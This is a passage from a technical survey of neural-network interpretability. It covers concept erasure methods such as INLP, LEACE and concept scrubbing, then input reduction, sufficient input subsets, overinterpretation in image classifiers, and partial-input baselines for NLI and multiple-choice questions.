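The errors after erasure also fit the idea that BERT uses part of speech. With the target word masked, erasing coarse part of speech cut accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82% to 17% and on conjunctions from 78% to 4%. Accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. BERT began to predict content words where function words belong, for example "rotate" for "and". Across 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, noun and verb predictions rose from 200 to 3,982.

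If an edit erases a property and the model's behaviour changes, the inference is that the model had been using the property. This holds only if the edit did not damage anything else that affects the behaviour. Inferring from unchanged behaviour that the model did not use the property requires that the edit removed the property completely and that no later part of the network made up for the loss.

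### Information that survives

Linear erasure rarely removes a property completely. After INLP had reduced a linear classifier to chance on the GloVe gender task, a network with one hidden layer still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. A support vector machine with a radial kernel, which is also nonlinear, scored at chance on the same vectors, so the failure of one nonlinear probe is weak evidence that the property is gone.

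Information about the property can survive LEACE. For example, if two nouns lie at −2 and 2 on a line and two verbs lie at −1 and 1, both classes have mean 0, so LEACE changes nothing, but distance from zero still separates them perfectly. Even a threshold at 1.5 classifies three of the four words correctly, because LEACE's guarantee covers convex losses and accuracy is not a convex loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a similar point about AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random example with the property above one without it. Equal class means do not force the AUROC of every linear score to the chance value of 0.5.

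Traces of a property that survive erasure matter more in the middle of a network, where later layers can use them, than at the last layer, where only a linear output layer follows. Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part of speech from one BERT layer at a time and trained new probes on the layers after it. With the target word visible, these probes lost only 6 to 13 points when the property was erased from any of the first seven layers, but 17 to 46 points when it was erased from later ones.

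Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied whether a suppressed feature survives in networks small enough to trace, which compress 16 features into four numbers and then reconstruct them. They trained 30 such networks to stop reporting one feature, B, and then trained only the other 15 outputs. B's contribution to the four numbers shrank from a length of 0.2 to 0.0025, and a linear probe for B had an AUROC of 0.508. A probe built from decision trees still reached 0.718, so some signal remained, but a small amount of noise lowered that score to 0.506. The experiment suppressed B through training rather than projection, and Samanta and colleagues do not claim that language models behave the same way. But the result shows that a linear probe at chance cannot establish that a network has lost a feature.

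One response is to erase against stronger probes. *Shielded Representations* (2023) follows the INLP procedure but uses a neural network as the probe, and moves each vector in a direction determined by the probe's gradient there. This protects against a wider range of classifiers, but not all of them. Belrose and colleagues note that nonlinear erasers fitted to one type of classifier tend to fail against others. They conjecture that hiding a property from all nonlinear classifiers without ruining the vectors is intractable unless one knows how the data were generated.

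Information can also survive within subgroups. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that gender may be unreadable over a whole set of biographies but readable among the nurses alone. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's vectors for such biographies, and the average gap between men and women in a profession classifier's rate of correct predictions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they retrained the classifier on the erased vectors, the gap rose to 0.158. The vectors evidently still held something that correlated with gender, which the retrained classifier used.

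### Damage to other properties

An eraser can remove only information that correlates with the labels, but this can include information about other properties. For example, determiners are very common words, so erasing part of speech also removes some information about word frequency. A drop in accuracy might then come from losing the frequency information.

Elazar and colleagues tested whether erasing a property had also removed other information. To restore the property, they attached a vector encoding the correct label to each edited hidden state and retrained the output layer. Word accuracy recovered to 97% for coarse part of speech, but only to 74% for dependency labels, so the dependency edit had destroyed other information too. Full recovery suggests that an edit removed only the intended property, but doesn't prove it, because the retrained layer may have learned to use the label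 in place of other information the edit removed.

The damage also depends on the erasure method. Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT with both erasers. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions without completely erasing the property, while LEACE removed 17. INLP did the most harm at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11. Someone who used only INLP, without subtracting a random control, would have concluded that part of speech matters most in the middle of the network. Elazar and colleagues, who subtracted the control, had also found the largest effect at layer 11 when the target word was visible.

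When two features share a direction, even the smallest edit that erases one damages the other. Samanta and colleagues put features A and B on the same axis with opposite signs. LEACE reduced the AUROC of B's output from 0.853 to 0.502 but raised the error on A from 0.0203 to 0.0440. If the two directions have cosine ρ, a linear map that removes B and leaves A unchanged must stretch some vectors by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²). This factor is about 2.3 for ρ = 0.9, and no such map exists for exactly opposite directions. These results are consistent with the LEACE guarantee, which limits the average change to the vectors but doesn't protect every other feature. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* discusses a variant called SPLINCE, which protects one chosen task by preserving the covariance between the vectors and that task's labels.

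Overlap between linguistic properties is common in language models, at least at the level of single units. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2025) found that four parts of speech shared about 38% of their most active units in Gemma-2-2B. The overlap fell to about 18% with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each hidden state as a much longer vector with few non-zero entries.

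Fereidouni and colleagues also measured how much more an edit harmed the target concept than other concepts. One edit turned a unit down only to the extent that its current value was typical of the target concept. This worked better on the autoencoder's units than on the model's own in 38 of 40 comparisons. Switching units off completely worked better on the autoencoder's units in only 19 of 40. The autoencoder's more separable units therefore helped mainly when the edit was selective.

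### Later layers that compensate

A network may also change its behaviour in response to an edit. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a seven-billion-parameter language model from the Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured how much each layer added directly to the logit of the model's most likely next token. Then, one layer at a time, they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts and recorded how far the logit fell.

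For most layers, the logit fell by less than the layer's direct contribution. The fall should be at least as large as that contribution, since breaking a layer can also harm the layers that depend on it. In one example, after McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more than before. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the preferred token's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. A layer that contributes 1.0 to the logit would then appear to contribute only about 0.3.

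The backup heads described earlier show the same kind of behaviour. This model was trained without dropout, which had been proposed as an explanation because it randomly switches units off during training and so encourages redundancy. McGrath and colleagues replaced whole layers, leaving open whether networks also restore individual features. The probes that recovered part of speech in later BERT layers suggest that they can, although a surviving nonlinear trace could also explain their results.

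An edit can also miss information that has moved to other positions. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) studied image classifiers that rely on a visual cue, such as a water background in a picture of a bird. They replaced the hidden states at the cue's location with states from a matching image without the cue. This removed most of the cue's effect on the prediction in early layers but not in deep layers, because the information had spread. Attention also moves information between positions in text, so erasing a property from one token's hidden state could fail in the same way.

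Belrose and colleagues address compensation by erasing the property before every layer, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. They fit the edits in order, so that each takes account of the changes that earlier edits caused. They scrubbed part of speech from language models and measured prediction error in bits per byte of text, where lower is better:

| Model | No edit | Random directions removed | Part of speech scrubbed | Token frequencies only |
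|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

Removing random directions had almost no effect, so the increases are strong evidence that these models depend on the directions that encode part of speech. The size of the increases is harder to interpret, because after scrubbing, Pythia 12B predicted text worse than a method that uses only token frequencies. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should still be able to use those frequencies. Some of the increase therefore probably comes from other information that the edits removed, or from hidden states unlike any that occurred in training.

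## Input reduction

Input reduction removes the least important words one by one until only a few remain that are enough to keep the label, whereas Li and colleagues had searched for the fewest words whose removal flips it. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) found that the remaining words were mostly nonsense, although a reader of leave-one-out heatmaps would expect them to be the most heavily shaded ones. For example, a question about how Tesla spent some money was reduced to the single word "did".

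### The removal loop

The method starts from the label y that the model ranks first for a text x. The model's confidence is the probability f(y | x) that it gives to this label. The importance of word i is the fall in confidence when the word is missing:

g(x_i | x) = f(y | x) − f(y | x without word i)

This is a signed leave-one-out score, so it is negative for a word whose removal makes the model more confident in its prediction. Li and colleagues measured the effect on the correct label, but this score uses the label the model predicted, whether or not it is correct.

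Exact scores require one run of the model per word, so Feng and colleagues estimate them from the gradient. Suppose that zeros replaced the word's embedding e_i. To a first approximation, the confidence would fall by the dot product of the embedding and the derivative of the confidence with respect to it:

g(x_i | x) ≈ e_i · ∂f(y | x)/∂e_i

One forward and one backward pass through the network give this estimate for every word at once. HotFlip, a method that swaps tokens to change a model's output, uses a similar shortcut. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out that HotFlip would otherwise need a separate run for every possible swap. The formula estimates the effect of zeroing a word rather than deleting it, but Feng and colleagues report that it selected the same words for removal as the exact calculation.

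The loop has three steps:

1. Score every word in the current text.
2. Remove the word with the lowest score.
3. Run the model on the shorter text. If the prediction is the same, go back to step 1. If it has changed, restore the word and stop.

Input reduction can keep removing words even if the model's confidence falls a long way, because only the top-ranked label has to stay the same. In practice, confidence often rises, partly because the method first removes words with negative scores. These words count against the prediction, so removing them tends to make the model more confident in it.

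A single unlucky deletion can end the loop early, so Feng and colleagues added beam search to find shorter texts. Beam search explores several deletions in parallel. At each step, it may remove any of the k least important words, where k = max(1, min(5, L − 3)) for a text of L words. It can choose among five words in an eleven-word question and three in a six-word question. Once four words are left, it can remove only the least important one.

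### From eleven words to two

Feng and colleagues applied the method to three tasks, each with two inputs, and shortened only one of the two:

| Task | Left whole | Reduced | Mean words before | Mean words after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Paragraph | Question | 11.5 | 2.27 |
| SNLI | Premise | Hypothesis | 7.5 | 1.50 |
| VQA | Image | Question | 6.2 | 2.30 |

In SQuAD, the model answers a question by marking a span of words in a paragraph, and the loop had to preserve exactly the same span. The paragraph has to stay whole because it contains the possible answers. Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020) explain in *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering* that one could otherwise delete everything except the predicted answer and leave the model no alternative. In SNLI, the model decides whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis,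 contradicts it, or does neither (the neutral label). In VQA, the model answers a question about an image.

The models' confidence on the reduced inputs was slightly lower than on the originals for SQuAD and SNLI, and higher for VQA. In one SQuAD example, the paragraph describes how John Jacob Astor IV gave Tesla $100,000 to develop a lighting system, but Tesla spent it on his Colorado Springs experiments. The model answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" correctly with a confidence of 0.78. When the question was reduced to "did", the model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91.

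The models were DrQA for SQuAD, BiMPM for SNLI, and a network called Show, Ask, Attend and Answer for VQA. All three read text with recurrent encoders, which transformers have since replaced. Transformers tolerate similar deletions. *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad* (Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar, 2021) reports that RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, kept its prediction for 69% to 83% of texts, depending on the dataset, when the least important half of the tokens was deleted. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) reports that an average of 65.3% of the characters in prompts containing worked examples could be removed without changing the substance of a large language model's output.

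### The Broncos question

A complete reduction path shows where a question stops making sense. The paragraph in this example is about the practice sites and hotels of two football teams. The Panthers trained at San Jose State and the Broncos at Stanford University. DrQA predicts the first and last words of the answer separately, so each step has two confidences:

| Question | Confidence in first word | Confidence in last word |
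|---|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl ? | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl ? | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Where did practice for the Super Bowl ? | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Where did practice the Super Bowl ? | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Where did practice the Super ? | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Where did practice Super ? | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| did practice Super ? | 0.40 | 0.50 |

DrQA answers "Stanford University" at every step, even though the first deletion removes "Broncos", the only word that shows which of the two teams the question is about. DrQA chooses the span with the highest product of its start and end confidences, and this product rises from 0.80 to 0.81 when "Broncos" is removed. Measured by this change in confidence, "Broncos" has no importance.

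In the last row, removing "Where" cuts the product from 0.84 to 0.20, although Feng and colleagues write that confidence stays high throughout. The loop accepts this deletion because it only requires "Stanford University" to rank first. If it had also required confidence to stay high, it would have stopped at "Where did practice Super ?", which is still unanswerable but shows that the model used the question word.

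### What people made of the fragments

To find out whether the reduced texts contained enough information for a person to answer, Feng and colleagues took 200 examples per task that the model had answered correctly. One group of crowd workers answered the original versions and another answered the reduced ones. In a second test, workers saw an original text with two shortened versions, one from input reduction and one from random deletion down to the same length, and chose between the two. All figures are percentages, except that SQuAD accuracy is an F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words:

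| Task | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, reduced | Chose reduced over random |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.58 | 31.72 | 53.70 |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.40 | 27.66 | 42.31 |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.40 | 52.66 | 50.64 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.20 | 60.60 | 49.87 |
| VQA | 76.11 | 40.60 | 61.60 |

The models still answered all of these examples correctly, since input reduction never changes a prediction. People did much worse on SQuAD, VQA and the entailment class. They barely preferred the reduced texts to random ones, except in the entailment class, where they preferred the random ones.

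The other two SNLI classes fit this account less well. Accuracy on neutral examples hardly moved. "Neutral" means that the premise doesn't settle whether the hypothesis is true, so it is a sensible answer to a fragment that makes no clear claim. A tendency to choose it for such fragments would also explain why accuracy on entailment fell below the one third expected from guessing. People still got 60.6% of contradictions right, because some of the fragments conflict with their premises. A hypothesis about a man in a blue shirt, paired with a premise about a man in a black shirt, was reduced to "blue". Another, paired with a premise about a man adjusting dials, was reduced to "sleeping". Feng and colleagues say that the reduced examples lack the information to support any label, which is too strong for fragments like these.

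Input reduction also left sensible words in an example from Wallace, Tuyls and colleagues (2019), whose toolkit *AllenNLP Interpret* made the method available for many models. The words "in downtown" were enough for a name-tagging model to tag a location. Wallace, Tuyls and colleagues still class input reduction as an adversarial attack, a deliberate attempt to exploit a model's weaknesses, because the reduced inputs are usually nonsensical and yet get confident predictions.

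The human tests measure plausibility, not faithfulness. A heatmap with "Broncos" in the darkest shade would have looked much better to people, but it would have misdescribed the model, whose confidence hardly changed when the word was removed. Feng and colleagues therefore attribute this case to the model, not to the explanation method.

### Confidence in meaningless text

Feng and colleagues first attribute the nonsense to overconfidence. Training rewards a model for giving high probability to the correct label of real examples, but never for being unsure about "did practice Super ?", because no such question occurs in the training data. Image classifiers also sometimes label pure noise with high confidence. Earlier work on images called such inputs rubbish examples, and Feng and colleagues see input reduction as a way to turn a valid text into a rubbish example in small steps.

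Overconfidence often comes from training for too long, when a model keeps becoming more confident without getting more answers right. To test this, Feng and colleagues ran input reduction on versions of DrQA saved after every pass over the training data. The early versions gave similar results, so stopping sooner would not help. The usual correction for overconfidence, which divides all the model's scores by a constant before the softmax, doesn't help either. It makes every prediction less confident but never changes which label ranks first, so a fragment that kept its label before the correction would keep it afterwards.

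The fault appears in more than one network. When Feng and colleagues gave 150 reduced hypotheses from BiMPM to an SNLI model with a different architecture, it made the same prediction for 81.3% of them. Two models trained on the same data could share this behaviour because both are overconfident. The main rival explanation is that both learned to rely on the same cues in the data.

### Heatmaps that shift

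The second explanation is that a deletion may change the importance scores a lot even when it barely changes the model's output. Feng and colleagues call this second-order sensitivity, because gradient scores come from the first derivative of the output and changes in those scores depend on the second derivative.

In one example, the loop reduces the question "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest ?" to "What". It first removes "contest". In the resulting question, leave-one-out ranks "advertisement" as the most important word and "QuickBooks" as the least important. Once the loop removes "QuickBooks", "advertisement" becomes the least important word, so the loop removes it next.

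The leave-one-out formula shows what must have happened. Consider the confidence for four versions of the question:

| Version | Question |
|---|---|
| Both words | What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks ? |
| Without "QuickBooks" | What company won free advertisement due to ? |
| Without "advertisement" | What company won free due to QuickBooks ? |
| Neither word | What company won free due to ? |

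At first, the score of "advertisement" is the confidence with both words minus the confidence without "advertisement". After "QuickBooks" is deleted, the score is the confidence without "QuickBooks" minus the confidence with neither word. If deleting "QuickBooks" barely changed the output, both subtractions start from about the same confidence. The score can then collapse only if deleting "advertisement" lowers the confidence and deleting "QuickBooks" as well largely restores it. The change in the score equals the interaction score for the two words, which Shapley values average away. The published heatmap has no numbers, so the size of the shift is unclear.

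If words contributed independently, deleting one would not change the scores of the others. When words interact, a heatmap describes only the exact text it was computed for and may be wrong once a word is removed. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) had already shown something similar for images, where small changes could substantially alter the explanation without changing the predicted label. That paper searched for changes that would have this effect, whereas input reduction shifts the explanation just by removing the word that seems to matter least.

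### One deletion and many

Leave-one-out heatmaps often look reasonable for the same models whose input texts become nonsense under input reduction. These results are compatible because the two methods run the model on very different texts.

Leave-one-out removes a single word from the original text. The result is still fairly close to the training data, so the model's confidence is usually meaningful, and deleting a word like "terrible" from a film review lowers it. Input reduction starts the same way, but each later step compares an already shortened text with a slightly shorter one, and no step measures how much has been lost since the beginning. Once "Broncos" has been removed, the score of "practice" measures its effect on a question that already has no answer, and the model's confidence on such a question is unreliable.

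The loop also selects for the model's mistakes. It continues whenever the model keeps its prediction on a text that has become meaningless, and beam search favours the paths on which this goes on longest. A word that was important in the full sentence can become expendable as other words disappear, as "advertisement" did. Leave-one-out misses the importance of words that duplicate each other, but it doesn't search for the inputs on which the model's confidence is least justified.

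For this reason, the final fragment is a poor summary of what the model used in the original text. It shows that "did" and the paragraph together are enough to produce the answer, but not that "did" influenced the answer when the whole question was there. The method is better at revealing how a model behaves on incomplete input. For cases like the Broncos question, the sequence of deletions is more informative than the final fragment because it identifies the first deletion that should have mattered but didn't.

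### Training a model to be unsure

If overconfidence is the cause, then training a model to be uncertain about fragments should make the fragments more sensible. Feng and colleagues reduced every training example, collected all the shortest versions, and fine-tuned the models to maximize

Σ log f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(· | x̃))

The first sum covers the ordinary examples x with their correct labels y and rewards accuracy. The second covers the reduced examples x̃. H is the entropy, −Σ p log p over the labels, which is 0 when one label has all the probability and highest when all labels are equally likely (about 1.10 for SNLI's three labels). The constant λ sets the weight of the second sum and was 0.001 for SQuAD and SNLI and 0.0001 for VQA. Training alternated between two batches of ordinary examples and two of reduced ones.

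| Task | Reduced length before | Reduced length after | Model accuracy before | Model accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 2.27 | 4.97 | 77.41 | 78.03 |
| SNLI | 1.50 | 2.20 | 85.71 | 85.72 |
| VQA | 2.30 | 2.87 | 61.61 | 61.54 |

After fine-tuning, the models were as accurate as before, and the reduced texts were longer. The Tesla question was now reduced to "spend Astor money on ?", with a confidence of 0.52. Another question, "Who did the Broncos defeat in the AFC Championship game?", had been reduced to "Who the defeat the" before fine-tuning and was reduced to "Who Broncos defeat AFC Championship game" afterward. Fine-tuning on randomly shortened texts of the same lengths improved neither accuracy nor the length of the reductions, so the longer reductions depended on training with the particular fragments that had produced misplaced confidence.

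Longer reductions are weak evidence by themselves, since the model was trained directly to be less confident in short fragments. The repeated human tests are more informative. People's accuracy on the reduced texts rose from 31.7 to 51.6 on SQuAD and from 40.6 to 51.9 on VQA. It rose much less on entailment, from 27.7 to 32.4, while accuracy with full hypotheses was 76.4. On neutral examples it fell by about two points. People now preferred the reduced SQuAD questions to random ones 63% of the time, but for entailment their choices were still split almost evenly.

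Fine-tuning therefore corrects some of the overconfidence. It is unknown whether it also makes the heatmaps more stable, because Feng and colleagues report no test of this. As with Hase and colleagues' retraining, the new reductions describe the fine-tuned model, not the original.

The penalty also does not make a model better at reading in general. Longpre and colleagues applied a simplified version of it to BERT. People could then answer 43.5% of BERT's reduced SQuAD questions exactly, up from 32.0%, but the model's F1 scores on datasets not used for training fell by an average of 2.7 points. The effect varied considerably between datasets.

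A model can also learn to be unsure about one kind of damaged input but not others. In *Penalizing Confident Predictions on Largely Perturbed Inputs Does Not Improve Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) trained BERT to be unsure when the question was missing. Its entropy on such inputs reached the maximum of 11.9, but on inputs without function words such as "the" and "of" it was only 3.69, compared with 3.43 before. Training RoBERTa on four kinds of damage at once made it unsure about all four, but its F1 score on Natural Questions, a dataset built from search queries, dropped from 61.8 to 25.3.

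*Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (2018) proposes a different remedy. When scoring words, it replaces the model's confidence (its softmax probability) with a measure of uncertainty based on a text's nearest neighbours in the training data. A fragment like "did" could then count as unfamiliar even when the model gives its answer a probability of 0.91.

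## Whether the words left after reduction are real evidence

A reduced input that looks like nonsense, such as "did" in place of the Tesla question, has three possible explanations. It may be an accident of one model, whose output on strange inputs means little. It may reflect a real regularity in the dataset that people do not notice. Or it may be a product of the search, which tries many deletions and keeps the ones that this model happens to tolerate. The explanations predict different results:

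| Explanation | Another model given the fragment | A new model trained on fragments | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident of one model | Changes its prediction, unless it is overconfident in the same way | Does badly on new fragments | Cannot answer |
| Regularity in the data | Often keeps the prediction | Does well, even if no model guided the deletions | Cannot answer until they learn the regularity |
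| Product of the search | Changes its prediction | Does well only if a model's predictions guided the deletions | Cannot answer |

Human judgement is the least useful test for distinguishing the explanations, since all three predict that people will fail at first. Retraining is more informative, but it can mislead. Suppose that every film review contains commas and full stops, and that a classifier has a slight, meaningless tendency to answer "positive" to a comma and "negative" to a full stop. A search could then reduce positive reviews to commas and negative ones to full stops. A new classifier trained on these fragments would learn to predict the label from the punctuation, even though punctuation in the full reviews has nothing to do with sentiment.

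### Sufficient input subsets

Input reduction stops at the first deletion that changes the label, and it ignores falling confidence. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, changed both rules. Their sufficient input subset is a minimal set S of words for which

f(x_S) ≥ τ

Here f is the model's output for the decision in question, τ is a threshold such as 0.85, and x_S is the text with every word outside S masked. The mask is an average input value, so the text keeps its length. The search has two phases:

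1. Mask the word whose loss leaves the output highest, and repeat until no words remain, recording the order.
2. Starting from the fully masked text, restore the words in reverse order until the output reaches τ.

The search masks every word before restoring any because the output can fall below the threshold τ and recover later. It finds the smallest sufficient set on its own path, though a smaller one may exist elsewhere. It then masks that whole set and repeats the search on the remaining words, until those words alone can no longer bring the output up to τ. Finding the first subset in a 100-word text takes 5,050 runs of the model, compared with 101 for leave-one-out.

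The new search returns separate subsets, which helps when words duplicate each other. In "a superb, moving film", leave-one-out gave both adjectives a score of 0 when either alone was enough for a probability of 0.95. With τ = 0.9, the search returns two subsets for this classifier, "superb" and "moving". For the classifier that needs both words, it returns one subset containing both, so its results differ between the two classifiers, while the Shapley values were the same.

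Carter and colleagues trained an LSTM and a convolutional network, which detects short local patterns, to predict ratings from beer reviews. The subsets of words that produced high aroma ratings mostly look sensible, for example "grapefruit mango pineapple" and "smell amazing wonderful". Reduction therefore doesn't always leave nonsense. One likely reason is that these words alone had to produce a score above a high threshold, while "did" was accompanied by a whole paragraph.

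Still, one network's subsets were usually insufficient for the other. The convolutional network relied more on general praise such as "very nice", and the LSTM on combinations such as "complex aroma". Both are plausible signs of a good rating. A subset that is insufficient for the other network may therefore still be real evidence, which that network has learned to weigh differently.

### Overinterpretation in image classifiers

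Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, applied the same search to images and added the retraining test. They call it overinterpretation when a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that contain nothing meaningful to people. In their medical example, a cancer classifier relied on rulers, which appear in photographs when a dermatologist already suspects cancer.

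Adversarial examples expose a different fault. An attacker makes one by altering pixel values, often too slightly for people to notice, until the classifier gives a wrong answer. Carter and colleagues instead left 5% of the pixels at their original values and masked the rest, and the classifier gave the same answer as before. They argue that the patterns were already in the original image. This is true of the pixels they kept, but an image with 95% of its pixels masked is also a very unusual input.

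On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the ResNet18 network classified 94.8% of test images correctly from only the 5% of each image's pixels it had chosen. Four people shown such reduced images classified 19.2% correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. They had seen no training images, so the test doesn't show that people can't learn the patterns.

The chosen pixels hardly transferred to other networks. Given just those pixels, a second ResNet18 that differed only in its training run classified 25.8% of the images correctly, and two other kinds of network scored 29.2% and 27.5%. But new networks trained on the chosen pixels of the training images did almost as well on the chosen pixels of test images as networks normally do on whole images. Carter and colleagues conclude that the pixels contain valid statistical patterns of the dataset.

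Their own figures suggest another reading. All numbers here are percentages of test images classified correctly:

| Network that chose the pixels | Its accuracy on them | New network trained on them | New network's accuracy on them | Same kind of network, whole images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 94.76 | ResNet20 | 94.88 | 92.52 |
| ResNet18 | 94.76 | VGG16 | 94.88 | 93.69 |
| ResNet20 | 92.48 | ResNet18 | 92.53 | 95.17 |
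| ResNet20 | 92.48 | VGG16 | 92.47 | 93.69 |
| VGG16 | 93.27 | ResNet20 | 92.05 | 92.52 |
| VGG16 | 93.27 | ResNet18 | 92.57 | 95.17 |

The new network's accuracy follows that of the network used to select the pixels. ResNet20 did better with 5% of each image than with all of it, provided the pixels were selected using the more accurate ResNet18. Masking adds no information about what an image shows, so the improvement most likely comes from the selection. Carter and colleagues selected pixels, in test images too, by how well they supported the first network's predicted class. They used the predicted class so that the selection wouldn't reveal the true class when the network was wrong, but the predicted and true classes match for about 19 images in 20. The new network could learn to recover the first network's prediction from the remaining pixels, as in the example of the commas.

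In a cleaner test, networks trained and tested on 5% of pixels, chosen at random rather than by a model, scored between 50% and 54%. Sparse pixels therefore carry a real regularity that people would not expect, but this experiment supports a much weaker one than the 92% to 95% suggests. Other details also suggest that the search contributed to the higher scores. The pixels chosen for ResNet20 clustered along the bottom border because of how the program broke ties, and a faster version of the search produced subsets concentrated at the edges.

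On ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, some subsets do seem to reflect regularities in the data. One for "giant panda" included bamboo, and one for "traffic light" consisted of sky.

### Minimal questions across models

When Feng and colleagues tried reduced SNLI hypotheses on a second model, most kept their label. Longpre and colleagues examined transfer more systematically for question answering. They reduced questions with DrQA, BERT and XLNet (another pretrained transformer), and used six training datasets with different sources and annotation rules.

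Jaccard similarity measures the overlap between two reduced questions as the number of words they share divided by the number of distinct words across both. It averaged 57.1% between models that differed only in the random seed used for training, compared with 13.8% for questions cut to the same length by deleting words at random. Between different kinds of model, it was 26% to 32%. The fragments therefore depend partly on the model, but much less than they would if they were accidents of a single training run.

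In their transfer test, one model answered questions that another had reduced. For example, a NewsQA model shortened questions from NewsQA, a dataset of news articles, and a model trained on SQuAD answered them. On average, accuracy on these fragments was 46.6% of the way from accuracy on randomly shortened questions to accuracy on full ones. No model was retrained on fragments, so none could have learned to infer answers from which words had been deleted. This makes the transfer test better evidence than the CIFAR-10 retraining.

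Quirks of one dataset can't easily explain the result either, because the two models were trained on different datasets. Longpre and colleagues suggest that the fragments contain useful signals that people can't interpret. Some of those signals may be ordinary. For example, "who" limits the answer to people or organizations, and a paragraph may mention only one. Question words are among the words most often left after reduction, although they are also very common in full questions. People gave the exact answer for 17% of the random fragments and about twice that share of BERT's fragments, so they could use some of the signal too.

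The most common reduced question on SQuAD was the empty string, which made up 40% of cases. In these cases the model gave the same answer from the paragraph alone, and the question had no words left that could explain that answer.

### Predicting the label from half the input

The clearest evidence for regularities in the data comes from partial-input baselines, which involve no search. These are classifiers trained with one part of every example missing. In natural language inference, the missing part is usually the premise, which leaves only the hypothesis. The task then makes no sense, because whether the hypothesis follows depends on the premise.

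*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) traces the success of such classifiers to how crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. For a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote a contradiction by saying that she is "not" taking money for them. Another wrote a neutral hypothesis by adding a purpose, that she sells them to help provide for her family. Negation and purpose clauses therefore became clues to the label, and a simple classifier that counts words and word pairs could use them.

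Models can often predict SNLI labels from the hypothesis alone. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, cite a hypothesis-only classifier by Poliak and colleagues (2018) that beat the most-common-label baseline on SNLI by 35 points. Srikanth and Rudinger's own hypothesis-only classifier, built from RoBERTa, was 70% accurate, compared with 91% when it was also given the premise.

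Replacing the crowd workers with language models does not remove the clues. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers given only the hypothesis were highly accurate on data written by three language models. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses also did much better on another model's than on SNLI, so the models' hypotheses may share clues that differ from those in SNLI.

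These results make it likely that some reduced SNLI hypotheses keep their label because a surviving word is a real clue to it. They are weaker evidence about SQuAD, where the answer is a span of the passage rather than a fixed label that a word could predict.

### Multiple-choice answers without the question

Large language models can pass a similar test without retraining. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four models the answer choices from multiple-choice questions without the questions themselves, along with a few worked examples in the same form. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, the models beat the baseline of always giving the most common answer, by up to 33 points.

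Balepur and colleagues tested three explanations. They checked for memorized test questions by keeping the question but making all four choices identical or leaving them out, so only a model that remembered the correct letter could succeed. Accuracy stayed near the baseline. They checked for telltale wording by having the models judge each choice separately. This worked less well than showing all four together on two of the three datasets, so the models were apparently comparing the choices.

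Finally, they had the models guess the missing question and then answer it. On those two datasets, accuracy was about the same as with the choices alone. In 43 successful cases where one of the choices answered LLaMA-2's guessed question, 42% of the guesses had the same meaning as the original question.

This strategy is easier to see in models that reason in writing before they answer. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the answer choices, and all of them beat guessing. GPT-5 answered 55.7% of school science questions correctly this way. When the models wrote down a guess at the missing question, the guess matched the real question in 83% of the cases they answered correctly and 9% of those they got wrong. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, and Balepur and colleagues treat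 it as soft evidence.

Some successes did depend on a poor clue. One question asked which object would best demonstrate a heat-releasing reaction: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. After Balepur and colleagues replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the bottle.

The answer choices are real evidence about the answer, but partly because the model can infer what question someone would ask. A fragment can be enough because a capable model reconstructs what is missing. Explanations that treat the remaining words as nonsense don't account for this effect, which becomes more important as models improve.

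### Prompts pruned to gibberish

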